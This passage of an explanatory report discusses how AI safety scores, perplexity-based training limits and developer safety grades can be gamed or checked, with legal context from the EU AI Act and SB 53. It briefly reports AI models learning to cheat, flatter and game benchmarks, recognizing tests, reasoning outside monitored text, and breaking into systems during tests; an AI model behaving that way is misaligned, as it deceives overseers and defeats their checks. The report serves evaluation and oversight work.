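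Developers can also train models on the target metric itself. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results, produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery because it relentlessly optimizes imperfect metrics such as user approval and benchmark scores. He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to well-defined domains. Narrower domains make good results easier to define, but confining models to them wouldn't help a regulator assess the general models already in use.

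A score can rise for three main reasons: the model or company improved, the company reported more, or the measure was gamed. Suppose a model's refusal score rises from 0.90 to 0.97. Evaluators could write 500 new prompts of the same kind after training has finished and test both the old and new models on them. If the old model scores 0.90 and the new one 0.96, most of the gain is real. If the new one scores only 0.91, the developer mostly taught its model the old prompts, perhaps without meaning to. Evaluators should also check how often the new model refuses harmless requests.

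When a company's grade rises, knowing when it adopted a practice helps explain why. If the company gains credit for a whistleblowing hotline it set up last year, its practices probably improved. If the hotline has existed since 2022 and the company has only now mentioned it, the grade rose because of better reporting, as when AI21 Labs' transparency score tripled for an unchanged model. If the hotline exists on paper but nobody answers it, the company has gamed the grade. Better reporting is useful because it lets outsiders check the practice, but it doesn't by itself make anyone safer.

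### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about a related choice of measure in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare AI developers and inform shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

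Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here, N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, about 0.69. Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

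*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects current alignment auditing methods to work less well at that level. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they reach a concrete AI monitoring milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Such a limit has an advantage over a list of benchmarks because it would not require anyone to know in advance which dangerous capability to test for.

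Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a model has the same total prediction error over 130 tokens instead of 100, its loss per token falls from 1.00 to 0.77 without any gain in ability. Companies could correct for this by reporting loss per character on a shared text, as long as nobody trained on that text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that a model's position relative to earlier models in its own family matters most at first, and that comparison doesn't require a common scale.

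Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models appear in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

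| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In Kaplan's view, a model's loss indicates its likely minimum capability but not its maximum, which a limit on capability has to control.

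Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for low loss and the product could be just as good. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and adding other training objectives. Kaplan thinks it is harder to make a capability score look worse, because the company would have to weaken its product or lie. But a company could also lower the score by testing the model with poor tools or little effort. Test conditions already differ in the published comparison between the companies, where Claude models ran in their best internal setup and OpenAI's ran as available to the public.

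Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. As evidence, Anthropic published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through later training at the same time. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could partly explain its low score.

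However, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. He expects the monitoring models to improve too, but nobody can be sure they will keep up.

The first objection is strong enough to rule out a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki did not propose that, so he and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines made it seem. Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. If crossing the limit on any one of these measures stopped development, the system would work like a minimum rule. It would raise more false alarms than a single limit but be less likely to miss a dangerous model. Outsiders would also need to check the numbers. Faisal reports that Kaplan wants auditors inside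 the companies to do this because the most capable models are often unreleased.

### Whether developer grades predict harm

A developer's grade would be more useful in such decisions if companies with better grades went on to cause less harm, but nobody has shown this for AI. The AI Safety Index grades nine companies, so the rank correlation between better grades and less later harm would have to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

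Counting incidents is a poor way to measure harm unless the count takes use and disclosure into account. Here is an invented example:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 4 |
| Users | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Reported incidents per million users | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Share of incidents that it finds and reports | 50% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents per million users | 0.08 | 2.00 |

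A has ten times as many reported incidents, but B's estimated rate is 25 times as high as A's. The weak point of the calculation is the share of incidents that each company reports, because nobody can observe it directly. An outside group could estimate it by planting known failures or checking a random sample of logs. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, because a company whose agents run code all day has more chances to cause damage than one whose chatbot writes birthday messages.

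An index that gives credit for monitoring and disclosure will tend to favour companies that find and publish more of their own failures, so a careful company can get a good grade and still look worse on raw incident counts. Incidents also count towards the AI Safety Index's grades, so a fair test of whether the grades predict incidents can use only those that happen after the evidence cutoff.

Anthropic had the highest grade in that Index, and within months it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. This doesn't refute the grade. Suppose that well-run companies have a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and badly run ones 30%, and that a good grade makes it 80% likely that a company is well run. After one incident, that probability is:

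(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 57%

One incident should lower confidence in the company considerably, and a second, if independent of the first, would lower it to about 31%. A year without incidents is weaker evidence and would raise confidence from 80% to only about 84%.

Car crash ratings are an example of a safety score that has been successfully checked against real outcomes. Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared its side-impact ratings with deaths in real crashes. After adjusting for differences in drivers and vehicles, they found that drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die when hit on their side of the car than drivers of cars rated "poor". Drivers of "acceptable" cars were 64% less likely to die and drivers of "marginal" cars 49% less likely, so each step up in the rating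 went with fewer deaths.

Car safety ratings are easier to check against real outcomes than AI safety ratings are. The United States records nearly every fatal crash on public roads, many copies of the same car model stay in use for years, and the test imitates the event it is supposed to predict. The rating also covers only surviving a certain kind of crash, not avoiding one. AI raters could issue similarly narrow ratings. For example, they could compare a grade for protecting model weights with later thefts and the results of authorized break-in attempts. This is much more practical than comparing an overall grade with all the harm a company does.

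### What the law asks of evaluations

Legislators have mostly avoided setting a pass mark for safety scores. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

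California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to have a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and test whether their models reach them. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that overstates what a test showed may be taking a legal risk.

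Neither law specifies which test to use, how many trials to run, how to check the judge, how hard to try to bring out a dangerous capability, or what result should stop a release. There are good reasons to leave some of this out. If a law had named one benchmark in 2024, developers might now be legally required to run a test that nearly every model passes. But these gaps also let a developer satisfy much of the law with a weak test, as long as it describes the test accurately. The EU's Code of Practice adds detail, and technical standards could add more.

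The laws do use a single number to decide which models they cover. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ has high-impact capabilities. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier, and that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold that once identified the most capable models can stop doing so, even if no one games it.

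The incident reports that both laws require may be as valuable as the evaluations. If regulators published them in a consistent form, along with some measure of how much each model is used, researchers could start to check which scores and grades predict incidents.

### What public grades are good for

Even without that check, there is a good case for publishing grades. Few customers or legislators have time to read nine companies' safety documents, and a shared set of questions lets them quickly see which companies have published a safety framework. Grades also put pressure on companies, because executives dislike ranking below a rival, staff can cite a bad mark when asking for resources, and journalists report the results.

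A safety grade can put useful pressure on developers if the practices that raise it are worth adopting and easier to adopt than to fake. Reassuring customers requires more, because the grade has to predict harm reasonably well, and no AI rating has been shown to do that. A grade can therefore give Mistral a good reason to publish a safety framework without giving a hospital much reason to trust a chatbot.

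False assurance is likely to come from people who repeat the grade. A company may write "top-rated for safety" on a sales page and leave out that the top grade was a C+. A procurement officer may accept the grade in place of testing the product, or a manager may cite it after an accident as proof of due care. Raters can make this harder by putting an expiry date on each grade, listing beside it any serious incidents since the cutoff, and stating that the grade does not certify any product. They can't prevent it entirely, because a letter grade is easier to repeat than its caveats.

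### Common claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Model A did better than model B on this test." | The same prompts, judge and settings for both, and a margin of error for the difference |
| "Our model refuses harmful requests." | Prompts that resemble real requests and attacks, human checks of the judge, and the refusal rate for harmless requests |
| "Catastrophic failures are rarer than one in a million." | About three million representative trials without a failure, or separate tests of safeguards with evidence about how often they fail together |
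| "The model can't do this dangerous thing." | A serious attempt to make it succeed, with safeguards off, a stated budget, and signs that more effort no longer helped |
| "The new version is safer than the old one." | Both versions tested on prompts neither has seen, and evidence that the gain does not come from recognizing tests |
| "Our safety training worked." | Two copies of the same model, with and without the training, compared on safety and capability |
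| "This developer is more careful than that one." | Comparable evidence about what both companies do, and a gap larger than the disagreement between reviewers |
| "Highly graded developers cause less harm." | Later incidents at many companies, adjusted for use and disclosure |
| "We have complied with the law." | The documents, tests and incident reports that the particular law requires |
| "The model is safe." | A named use and group of users, separate results for each serious harm, tests of the complete product, and monitoring after release |
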